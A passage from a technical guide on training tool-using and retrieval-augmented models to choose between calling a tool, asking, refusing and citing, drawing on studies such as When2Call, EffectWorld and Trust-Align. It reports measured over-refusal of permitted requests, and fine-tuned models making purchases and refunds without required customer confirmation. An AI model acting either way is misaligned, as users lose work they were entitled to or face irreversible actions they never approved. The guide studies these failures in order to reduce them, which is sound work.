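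Ross and colleagues built When2Call's training set from APIGen's requests, using the language model Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral first sorted the requests, and the researchers kept those that need live information, a database or a specialised tool. Mixtral then wrote the near-misses and the incomplete requests. The researchers made incomplete requests only for tools with at least two required parameters, because a request that loses its only detail has almost no content left. Mixtral also wrote wrong responses to each request, such as an invented answer or a needless question, and these became the rejected responses in the preference pairs.

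### SFT and RPO in When2Call

Ross and colleagues trained three versions of each of two base models, which had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the baseline, they used SFT on general data and existing tool-use data. For the second version, they added When2Call's examples to the SFT mix. For the third, they trained the baseline further with RPO on When2Call's preference pairs.

When2Call's own SFT examples contain 2,000 calls, 2,000 follow-up questions and 2,000 refusals, so non-calls outnumber calls by two to one. Ross and colleagues combined them with other tool-use data until the ratio was reversed, with two examples of tool calling for each refusal or question. They report that this gave the best overall results of the ratios they tried, but they don't give results for the others. The table shows scores on BFCL, plus how often the model chose to call a tool on When2Call questions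 that came with no tools at all, in per cent:

| Model and training | Irrelevance detection | Accuracy on live calls | Calls a tool when none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 41.1 | 57.9 | 16 |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 67.5 | 51.7 | 4.3 |
| 4B, RPO with When2Call | 77.4 | 54.0 | 1.9 |
| 8B, baseline | 36.3 | 62.2 | 19 |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 61.0 | 57.5 | 7.0 |
| 8B, RPO with When2Call | 78.1 | 62.5 | 1.2 |

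SFT raised irrelevance detection by about 25 points in both models but lowered call accuracy by 5 or 6 points. RPO raised irrelevance detection further and lowered call accuracy less. BFCL has about 1,300 live prompts that need a call, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Given that margin, RPO left call accuracy roughly unchanged in the 8B model, and its 2.3-point advantage over SFT on calls in the 4B model could be due to chance.

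Random mismatches had the same problem. When Ross and colleagues added tool lists paired with unrelated general questions to the 4B model's SFT data, the model scored higher on When2Call but called tools too rarely on BFCL.

### The pairs that protect correct calls

In half of the preference pairs, the chosen response shows the correct behaviour and the rejected one shows one of the other three. For "Change the delivery address on order 48213", the chosen response might be a refusal and the rejected one a call to `lookup_order`. To keep RPO from making tool use worse, Ross and colleagues added an equal number of pairs in which the chosen response is a correct call and the rejected one is a corrupted copy. They corrupted calls by removing a required parameter, changing a value, or leaving out one of several calls. In the shop's data, a rejected response could look up order 48231 when the customer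 asked about 48213.

These pairs protect a narrower skill than their purpose suggests. Both responses start with the same text, and the probability of that shared text cancels when the loss compares them. If the responses first differ at token $k$, then

$$
\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)=\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t}).
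$$

In the pair with two order numbers, only the last digits and what follows them affect training. The pair trains the model to copy the number correctly once it has begun a call, but doesn't directly train it to begin one. The model has to learn that from pairs in which a call is preferred to a refusal, a question or an invented answer. Ross and colleagues deliberately included more of those pairs too. Of the 10,500 requests in their preference data, 4,500 need a call, 3,000 need a question and 3,000 need a refusal. They didn't test RPO without the damaged calls, so their results don't show how much the damaged calls contributed.

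The 8B model's choices on When2Call suggest that RPO did make it more reluctant to call:

| Training | Calls when a tool fits | Asks when a detail is missing | Refuses when no tool fits | Refuses when a tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97% | 27% | 17% | 0.5% |
| SFT with When2Call | 88% | 71% | 40% | 0.7% |
| RPO with When2Call | 77% | 64% | 66% | 10.7% |

Suppose 5% of the shop's requests are impossible and a tool fits the rest. At these rates, the RPO model would make about 127 more correct refusals and about 946 more wrong ones than the SFT model in every 10,000 requests. It would be the better choice only if a missed refusal were more than seven times as harmful as a wrong one.

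The true difference is probably smaller. These figures come from the multiple-choice test, whose prepared refusals are worded much like the ones RPO had made more likely. The RPO model's F1 score, which averages performance across the categories, rose from 52.4 to 66.1 when another model judged written replies instead. Its accuracy on BFCL's live calls is also evidence against a large loss. Before choosing between SFT and RPO, the shop should count refusals in written replies to requests that its tools can meet.

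### Tests of the ratio in small models

Salesforce released 60,000 APIGen examples of function calls. According to Ross and colleagues, none of them covers a case where the right tool is missing. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that as models trained on this data got better at calling functions, they got worse at detecting irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore removed the correct function from the tool list in 7,500 of the examples and replaced each answer with an empty list.

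Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on sets of 10,000 examples to find what share should have no correct tool. As that share rose, irrelevance detection improved and call accuracy fell. The overall BFCL score was highest at about 10%. That score combines the two skills in the benchmark's own proportions, which may not match the mix of requests a shop receives. Lin and colleagues also warn that the best share may change with the model and data.

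They also replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training, so the model had to rely on the descriptions. This might help with near-misses, because a tool's name often matches the subject of a request that the tool can't meet. However, they tested this masking by measuring correct calls on other benchmarks, and didn't isolate its effect on refusals.

Liu and colleagues did not run a comparable test of their 8,000 examples. Their larger model detected irrelevant tools on 80.4% of BFCL's prompts, compared with 57.1% for the model they started from. But they did not train a version without the refusals, and their prompt also told the model to refuse when no function would work.

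In very small models, detecting irrelevant tools and calling relevant ones can be almost incompatible skills. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model that, after training on single calls, detected irrelevant tools on only 15.3% of prompts. Making multi-turn conversations 21% of the mix raised this to 90.7%, but accuracy on simple calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%.

### Refusals hidden in public tool data

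Kovalenko and Redchych lost correct tool calls even though they weren't trying to teach refusals. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. Each tool is labelled by its effect: computing something, reading data, making a change the user can later correct, or doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. The assistant must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. A program replays the model's calls and checks the result, so scoring needs no human or model judge.

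A LoRA adapter for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 5,976 examples of office tasks and 15,001 examples from three public tool-use datasets. The model's success rate on new office tasks rose from 52.6% to 99.4%. It also improved on tasks in a simulated online shop whose tools were not in its training data. But its accuracy on BFCL's author-written calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

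Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to the public data. About 780 examples, less than 4% of the mix, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that..." About 16% of all examples opened without a tool call. Their own office data also included an arithmetic question answered in prose. The model apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a calculation, or to work it out without a tool, and many of BFCL's author-written prompts look like calculations. Accuracy fell less on live prompts, from 76.2% to 58.2%. The office tests didn't reveal the problem because every request in them either needed a call or was clearly off-topic.

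The repaired mix left out 1,751 public examples with refusal templates, limited openings without a tool call to 5% of each public source, and dropped the arithmetic question. Tool-call accuracy recovered to 84.8%. Because the repair combined all three changes, the experiment doesn't show how much of the earlier drop in accuracy came from the templates.

The filter also removed correct refusals, so every public example that remained contained a call. Irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% before training to 75.0%. It fell much further in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same filtered mix, from 81.2% to 35.4%. A better filter would delete only the refusals where a tool in the prompt could have met the request.

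### Missing tools and near-misses

The model's remaining errors were calls to tools that only partly matched the request. It called a tool that calculates the internal rate of return when asked for the external one, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in three other fine-tuned models. They made 34 errors in total on BFCL's irrelevance prompts, and every error was a call to a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request.

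*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) offers the explanation that models tend to call a tool when the details of a request fit the tool's parameters, even if the tool serves a different purpose. In its example, a user asks about a PlayStation game and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The tool needs a title and a region, and the user has supplied both. "Change the delivery address on order 48213" has the same problem, because it contains the order number that `lookup_order` requires. Fine-tuning is not the only cause. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models avoided irrelevant tools on an average of 80.2% of prompts, and error rates among open models reached 37.5%.

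Kovalenko and Redchych tried two fixes. In the first, they took 10% of the office tasks, removed the tool each one needed, and wrote a short refusal naming the missing capability. In the second, they took public requests that had been answered with a tool call and replaced the original tools with one to three tools on a similar subject, taken from other examples. They gave these near-misses to Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning it, and when it declined, they used its reply as the training response. It declined 3,831 of 6,000 candidates, and 1,500 of those replaced ordinary public examples.

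The last two columns below come from 547 tasks in the simulated online shop. The last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds the model made without the customer's confirmation.

| Training mix | Accuracy on author-written calls (%) | Irrelevance detection, author-written (%) | Irrelevance detection, live (%) | Shop tasks solved (%) | Unconfirmed irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
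| None | 88.0 | 88.8 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 7 |
| Raw mix | 31.4 | 95.8 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 37 |
| Filtered mix | 84.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 24 |
| Filtered, with missing-tool refusals | 87.0 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 42 |
| Filtered, with near-miss refusals | 86.7 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 64 |

Adding training examples of refusals for missing tools had no effect on irrelevance detection for author-written prompts and lowered it for live ones. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model learned to refuse when no plausible tool was present, which doesn't help when BFCL offers a tool with a plausible name. The examples did make the model less likely to reply to people who had never emailed, and its success on those tasks rose from 19% to 58%.

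Training on the same refusals made weaker models do less overall. Falcon3-3B went from about six tool calls per task in the online shop to almost none, and its success rate there halved.

Adding near-miss examples restored irrelevance detection to the untrained model's level without reducing call accuracy. This supports the idea that refusal examples should include a tool that looks right but isn't. But the near-miss set was also larger and more varied than the missing-tool set. It had 1,500 examples with tools from many public sources, while the missing-tool set had about 600, all with office tools. Some of the improvement may have come from those differences.

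Keeping only the near-miss candidates that the untrained model declined removes requests that the offered tool could have met. But it also removes the hard cases, where the untrained model wrongly made a call, and this limits how much training on near-misses can improve the model. That may be why the trained model only matched the untrained one. A team that wants to do better could have people label some of the discarded candidates.

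### Skipped confirmations on unfamiliar tools

The near-miss model took 64 irreversible actions without confirmation in the online shop, compared with 24 for the filtered mix and 7 for the untrained model. Its success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, and on purchases from 32% to 7%, because it acted without asking first. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the new examples made the model better at choosing between calling a tool and refusing, but worse at the step in between, where it proposes an action and waits.

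It is unclear how much of the increase is due to near-misses, because they trained this version only once. When they trained a different variant twice, one run made 16 unconfirmed actions and the other made 53. Still, every adapter they trained by SFT alone on Qwen3-4B made more unconfirmed actions than the untrained model, so there is good evidence of the general problem.

They also tried adding each tool's effect to its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model would learn to confirm actions regardless of the tools' names. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. A shop that adds an `update_address` tool would be safer having the surrounding program block the call until the customer confirms it.

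Some features of EffectWorld may not carry over to real customers. Its requests come from templates, it has only nine kinds of training task, and its simulated user agrees to every proposal, including wrong ones.

### Training against bad responses

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether a model learns more when its training data includes mistakes to avoid. They made about 7,600 pairs, each with a good and a bad next step at the same point in a conversation. Most of the bad steps were mistakes in office tasks, such as repeating a lookup or deleting an event without asking. In the largest class, 13% of the pairs, the good step was a correct tool call and the bad step was a stock refusal.

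Starting from the model trained on the filtered mix, they continued training in several ways for the same number of steps. A control version had more SFT. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in the bad step, with the loss

$$
-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\bigr),
$$

where $S$ is the part of the bad step that differs from the good one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does much the same, but weakens the push as the bad step becomes unlikely relative to a reference model. The researchers also tried DPO. The first three columns are percentages:

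| Further training | Irrelevance detection | Accuracy on live calls | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (control) | 77.5 | 76.3 | 83.7 | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 66.2 | 77.9 | 62.9 | 16 |
| NPO | 58.3 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 16 |
| DPO | 69.2 | 76.3 | 67.1 | 5 |
| Unlikelihood, refusal pairs only | 36.2 | 79.4 | 87.8 | 16 |
| Unlikelihood, no refusal pairs | 74.2 | 76.5 | 66.0 | 23 |

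None of the methods that used all the pairs beat the control on the shop tasks or on a harder set of office tasks. When trained on refusal pairs alone, the model called tools for almost every request. This helped on tests where most requests need a call but ruined irrelevance detection.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the log-odds that the model makes a call are $f(x)+b$, where $f(x)$ measures how well the tool fits request $x$ and $b$ is a general readiness to call. Let $p$ be the resulting probability of a call. A pair that prefers a call has the loss $-\log p$, and one that prefers a refusal has the loss $-\log(1-p)$. A training step then changes $b$ in proportion to

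$$
\sum_{\text{call preferred}}(1-p)\;-\sum_{\text{refusal preferred}}p .
$$

If the call is the preferred response in every pair, the second sum is empty and training keeps raising $b$. The model can then satisfy all the pairs without using any information about the tools. This was the case in EffectWorld, where the call was preferred in every refusal pair. If a refusal is preferred in some pairs, raising $b$ makes the model do worse on those, so it can satisfy both kinds of pair only by improving $f(x)$. A real network has no separate $b$, but a small adapter can easily learn a shift that applies to every request.

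The office mistakes caused a different problem by leading the model to avoid correct actions that resembled them. One class of pairs penalised handling items one at a time when a single call was enough. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several products to a cart fell from 96% to 30%. The main losses from unlikelihood training recurred in a second training run, but NPO's results varied widely between runs.

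An earlier attempt damaged the tool-call format because the loss penalised the closing tag, which appears in both good and bad steps. The models trained with NPO and DPO then left 29% to 68% of their calls unclosed. The training loss looked excellent throughout, so a developer who tries these methods should run the model on test tasks during training.

### Why preference pairs helped in When2Call

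When2Call's pairs rank a refusal above a call when no tool fits, a call above a refusal when one does, and a question above both when a detail is missing. By the argument above, a model cannot satisfy them all just by calling more or refusing more, which is the most likely reason for the difference. The choice of method seems to matter less, because DPO, which closely resembles RPO, also failed to help in EffectWorld.

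Ross and colleagues' RPO model also had more to learn from the chosen responses, because it had not seen When2Call's refusals and questions before RPO began. Kovalenko and Redchych's models had already trained on the good steps and solved over 99% of ordinary office tasks, so only the bad steps were new.

Their control had more SFT on good examples, which let them measure what the bad steps added. When2Call has no such control. Its RPO model trained on more requests than its SFT model, in different proportions, and also on the damaged calls. The RPO recipe as a whole worked better than the SFT recipe, but the rejected responses may not be the reason.

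A direct test would compare training on near-miss preference pairs in both directions with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The shop could run a small version, with the refusal as the chosen response and the lookup as the rejected one for "Change the delivery address on order 48213", and the reverse for "When will order 48213 arrive?"

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) trained two models with about 1 billion parameters on When2Call's preference data. The Llama model got better at refusing but worse at asking follow-up questions, both with an established preference method and with one that limited errors only on average. Ross and colleagues' 8B results show a similar pattern, with RPO scoring higher than SFT on refusals but lower on questions. Hounie and colleagues got more even results by setting, for each example, a minimum probability for the correct response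 and a maximum for each wrong one. Their scores measure the choice of behaviour but not the accuracy of the tool calls.

When2Call's training experiments use models of up to 8 billion parameters, and EffectWorld's use models of up to 4 billion. Larger models may more easily learn to recognize when a tool fits, which would reduce the trade-off, but neither study tested this.

### Questions that need no tool

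When2Call's training data contains no requests that the model should answer directly. A developer who relied on it alone would train the model to respond with a call, a question or a refusal whenever tools are available. But a customer who asks the shop's assistant how many grams are in a kilogram should get an answer, even though neither tool supplies it.

Even without any refusal training, models can fail to answer questions they know when the prompt includes a tool they don't need. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 questions that they could answer from memory, first without a tool and then with a related but unnecessary one. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify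 an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool in the prompt it replied that it could only provide weather information.

A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4% and one model's score by 45.6 points, but it also made models use tools less when they needed them. Paturi and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. The shop could add ordinary questions with direct answers to its training data, using the same tools in the prompt as in its refusal examples. It could score those answers for both correctness and the absence of a tool call.

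## Teaching citation and refusal when evidence is missing

Developers often teach a model to cite sources and to refuse when evidence is missing in the same training, because both depend on matching a claim to a passage that supports it. For example, when a customer asks whether a kettle's lid contains a particular plastic, a shop's AI assistant should search the manuals with `search_documents`, which will almost always return something. The model then has to decide whether the passages answer the question or are only about the same kettle.

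### What a training example contains

A widely used format comes from Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving passages and placing them in the model's prompt.) Each example has a question, several numbered passages, and a response in which every statement ends with the numbers of the passages behind it. If the passages don't suffice, the response is a refusal with no claims or citations. The shop's examples might look like this:

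| Question | Passages in the prompt | Response to train on |
|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have to return unopened headphones?" | 1: returns policy, with a 30-day period. 2: headphone manual | "You have 30 days from delivery (passage 1)." |
| The same question | 1: delivery policy. 2: headphone manual | "I couldn't find a return period for headphones in our policies." |
| "Can I return opened headphones, and who pays the postage?" | 1: returns policy that covers opened items but not postage | An answer to the first part that cites passage 1, and a statement that the policy doesn't cover postage |

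The developer needs a definition of "suffice" to label these examples consistently. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given their information, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the passages support at least one claim in the reference answer. The two rules classify the postage question differently, and a partial answer avoids forcing it into either category.

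Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency doesn't require a reference answer, so a developer can apply it to production logs. They found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, labelled sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 difficult cases, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Their definition of insufficient evidence also covers ambiguity. For example, a passage that places Ali in Paris is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Similarly, if a manual lists different lid materials for two kettles and the customer hasn't said which one they own, the model should ask.

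The developer must also decide whether the model may answer from memory. Song and colleagues train their models to use only the supplied passages. The shop would probably want that restriction for questions about its own policies, but not for general knowledge such as the number of grams in a kilogram. The system prompt should state the rule, and the training responses should follow it.

### Citations that exist and citations that support

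A citation can point to a real passage that has nothing to do with the claim. Suppose the prompt contains five passages, the first is the returns policy, and the third is the headphone manual:

| Response | Does the cited passage exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days (passage 7)" | No | No |
| "30 days (passage 3)" | Yes | No |
| "30 days (passages 1 and 3)" | Yes | Passage 1 does, and passage 3 adds nothing |
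| "30 days (passage 1)" | Yes | Yes |

A short program can check that every cited number matches a passage in the prompt. Checking support takes a person or a model that judges whether one text entails another. Song and colleagues use such a model to compute two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages support:

$$
R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the passages cited for } s_i \text{ together entail } s_i\right],
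$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the statements in a response. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute. Under the usual rule, a citation counts if the cited passages support the statement and this citation either supports it alone or is needed for the others to do so. The third response in the table therefore has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, is 67%.

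Neither measure shows whether the policy is current or whether the statement answers the customer's question. Refusals contain no citations, so neither measure applies to them, and the tests also need to measure refusal recall and over-refusal.

### Generating cited examples from a company's own documents

*ALoFTRAG* (Devine, 2025) describes a way to make cited examples without human labels or a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rates each document for useful information, then writes a question and answer from it. A search model finds the nine most similar other documents. The program shuffles all ten, and the training response gives the number of the correct document followed by the answer. Devine then trains a LoRA adapter on these examples.

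Before training, the model gave the right answer but cited the wrong document in 19.7% of cases, averaged over 20 datasets. In one Japanese dataset that Devine examined, the cited documents did not contain the answer. Training cut the average to 10.1%, or to 6.3% when Devine skipped a step in which the model filtered its own questions and answers. The share of responses that cited the right document rose from 69.4% to 77.7% with the filter and 82.9% without it, so the filter apparently did more harm than good. The gains were uneven. On a Swahili dataset, citation accuracy fell from 54.6% to 32.1% after training with the filter, even though more of the answers were right.

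Every prompt in this procedure contains the correct document, so the model is never trained on a case where it should cite nothing. The shop could create such cases by deleting the correct document and changing the response to a refusal. It would first have to check that none of the remaining documents answers the question.

Examples with sufficient and insufficient evidence should otherwise look alike. *GRACE* (2026) warns that randomly splitting the data into these two classes can let a model tell them apart by superficial patterns. It instead edits the retrieved passages, keeping their number fixed and the unedited ones in their original order, and balances the classes. If the shop deleted a document, refusal prompts would have nine documents and the others ten, and the model could learn to refuse based on that difference. The shop should replace the deleted document with an unhelpful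 one.

*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) uses a similar method on specialist documents in Greek. A larger model tries to answer each of 40,000 queries from the correct passage alone, and if it can't, the query becomes a refusal example. The program then adds two to five similar but unhelpful passages in random order. An audit found two problems that the shop could easily reproduce. All 30,903 cited answers cited exactly one passage, so the data couldn't teach a model to combine sources. The refusals used only two stock sentences, and this kind of repetition led to more over-refusal in Kim and Kim's safety experiments.

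### Three mixes that failed to increase refusals

Joren and colleagues tested directly whether adding "I don't know" to training data makes a model abstain when its passages are insufficient. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on 2,000 examples from one of two question sets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts. The first mix kept all the original answers. In the second, they changed 400 randomly chosen answers (20%) to "I don't know". In the third, they changed 400 answers chosen from examples that a model had judged to have insufficient context. The results are in per cent, and every row used retrieved passages:

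| Training | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstains | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstains | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Original answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| 20% changed at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 20% changed where context was insufficient | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

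Models trained on either altered mix abstained more often than the model trained on the original answers, but much less often than the untuned model. Joren and colleagues don't explain why, though their settings suggest several causes.

Of the 2,000 examples, 1,600 still rewarded an answer. Training on answers alone eliminated abstention, and 400 examples of "I don't know" were not enough to bring it back.

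The labels also gave the model little basis for abstaining on any particular question. In the random mix, nothing in the prompt predicts which answers were changed to "I don't know", so the best fit is to give that response a 20% probability on every question. A model that always gives its most probable response would then never abstain.

The third mix has a similar flaw, although it looks better designed. About 56% of the 2,000 HotpotQA examples, or roughly 1,120, had insufficient context. Only 400 of those had their answers replaced with "I don't know", and the other 720 kept their answers. By the same calculation as for Shopify's conflicting labels, a model that best fits this data would abstain with probability $400/1120$, or about 36%, when the context is insufficient, so it would still be more likely to answer. If the model had drawn its responses at random in these proportions, it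 would have abstained on about 20% of all questions under either mix. It abstained on only 1% to 2%, which suggests that it usually gave the more likely response.

Joren and colleagues' choice of checkpoint may have lowered abstention further. Their results varied widely between checkpoints, and they kept the one with the most correct answers, which tends to favour a model that guesses.

A team that forbids answers from memory should relabel every example with insufficient context instead of stopping at a quota. If the team allows such answers, it should first check which questions the model can answer without help, because some of the existing answers may be worth keeping. The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, because they knew the answer, inferred a missing step or guessed well.

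More consistent refusal data can raise abstention. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes teaching 150 new facts to Llama-3.1-8B while raising the share of abstention data from 10% to 50%. Abstention rose by nearly 53%, while question-answering accuracy fell by 6.2%.

Joren and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from a sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. Withholding the riskiest answers raised the share of correct answers among the rest by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Developers can adjust the threshold for withholding answers without retraining, which is useful if they know how serious each kind of error is.

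### Trust-Align's preference pairs

Song and colleagues' method, Trust-Align, used preference optimisation to teach both citation and refusal. For each of about 10,000 questions, they found five documents that together covered as much of the reference answer as the top 100 search results did. They then mixed relevant and irrelevant documents to produce about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable prompts, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but didn't support an answer.

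GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by joining the reference claims to their citations, and unanswerable questions received a fixed refusal. For the rejected responses, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the source datasets and collected its mistakes. It made at least one on about 41,000 prompts:

| Mistake | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| Missing or inaccurate claims | 14,783 |
| Answering when it should refuse | 13,067 |
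| Needless citations | 12,656 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 9,592 |
| Refusing when it should answer | 8,786 |

A response could contain several mistakes. Song and colleagues kept the worst half of the responses, which left about 19,000 pairs for DPO. In some pairs the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer, and in others it is the reverse, whereas EffectWorld's refusal pairs are one-sided.

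After training on answerable examples alone, Llama 3 8B answered every question in the ASQA set, although the passages could answer only 64% of them. With refusals in the training data, it answered 56%. Its refusal score, the average of the F1 scores for refusing and answering correctly, rose from 39, which is what a model that answers everything scores on this set, to 65. Its citation score also rose, from 81 to 88. Learning to refuse may have improved citation by removing answers that had no good passage to cite.

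DPO helped citation more than refusal. Compared with SFT, it raised the same model's citation score from 81 to 88, while the refusal score fell from 66.1 to 65.5. Citation scores improved in 25 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. A team with limited time could therefore use SFT to teach refusal when evidence is missing and use preference pairs only for citation errors. It could also train separate adapters for the two skills, an option covered later.

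More recent tests show that the method also leaves many answerable questions unanswered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that Trust-Align raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% for a 3B model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for a 7B model. But the trained models attempted only about 43% of answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. The 7B model's answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The comparison is partly unfair, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align trains models not to give. It still shows what would happen if the shop trained the assistant on strict examples and then expected it to answer general questions.

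### Matching the training answers to what the model knows

Training examples without passages can also encourage a model to make up facts. If a response contains facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, SFT rewards it for stating facts it hasn't learned.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by first asking the model every training question. It kept the correct answer in each example, but added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if not. On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained this way refused 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those sets contained no answerable questions, so the figures don't measure over-refusal.

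Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, check individual claims instead of whole answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has a stronger model split each training response into claims and write five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims and writes a refusal if too little remains.

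Qwen3-4B was trained on 3,468 conversations and asked for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 36% of its claims were supported and it refused four requests. After Recall Rewrite, 56% were supported, but it refused 252 requests and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Much of the improvement in the percentage came from the model declining to write about obscure people.

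A second experiment separates the effect of the refusals from that of the answers. Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model knew:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
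| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same number of refusal examples produced 214 refusals in one case and four in another. When the answers contain only known facts, the model can fit the data by refusing on unfamiliar subjects, but when they contain unknown facts, other examples train it to answer on those subjects. This conflict is similar to the one in the third *Sufficient Context* mix. The experiment used one model, and some of the difference may be due to the answers containing fewer claims as the known share fell.

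The same thing could happen with the shop's logs. If an old reply gave a warranty period that appeared in none of its retrieved passages, training on it would teach the model to invent details and would counteract the examples that teach it to refuse when evidence is missing. Becker and colleagues report that earlier research made answers more faithful by removing training examples that were unfaithful to their retrieved passages. The shop could therefore check its general data and logs as carefully as its synthetic refusals.

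Recall Rewrite also increased wrong refusals. One test replaced words in real questions with invented concepts, and had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Refusal recall rose from 50.7% to 79.1%, but precision fell from 67.7% to 62.6%. Those figures imply that the share of answerable questions the model refused roughly doubled, from 24% to 47%. The model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those were creative-writing tasks that needed no facts. A developer who uses this method should add matching requests that the model should answer, as with safety refusals.

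### When the passages are irrelevant but the model knows the answer

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when their own knowledge conflicts with the passages they are given. They first sorted questions by how reliably each model could answer them from memory, then gave the model no passages, only irrelevant ones, or a mix of relevant and irrelevant ones.

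Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer reliably. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them. With one useful passage and nine irrelevant ones, it again refused none. Irrelevant retrieved passages can cause over-refusal even before refusal training.

Zhou and colleagues then compared ways of fine-tuning the model. In the table, overall accuracy counts both correct answers and correct refusals, and all figures are percentages:

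| Training examples | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, ten irrelevant passages | Over-refusal, one useful passage in ten | Overall accuracy, one useful passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.0 | 0 | 86.3 |
| R-Tuning, without passages | 67.8 | 45.7 | 6.6 | 83.0 |
| Irrelevant passages; refuse if the model doesn't know | 27.0 | 62.0 | 17.1 | 78.7 |
| Useful passages; always answer | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 82.7 |
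| Irrelevant passages as in the third row, plus mixed passages that always lead to an answer | 2.0 | 46.0 | 0 | 82.7 |

R-Tuning almost doubled over-refusal when the passages were irrelevant. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best results when the test passages were also irrelevant, but the worst when one was useful. The passages in that training set never helped, so whether the model should refuse depended only on its own knowledge, and it learned to neglect the passages. Every trained model did worse than the untrained one when a useful passage was available.

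The mixed training set in the last row should have taught the model to use good passages and refuse without them. It avoided over-refusal, but when all the passages were irrelevant, the model refused only 8.6% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 54.1% for the version in the third row. The answer examples seem to have outweighed the refusal examples again. Each refusal in the shop's training data should therefore have a counterpart with the same question and a useful passage.

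### Searching again or stopping

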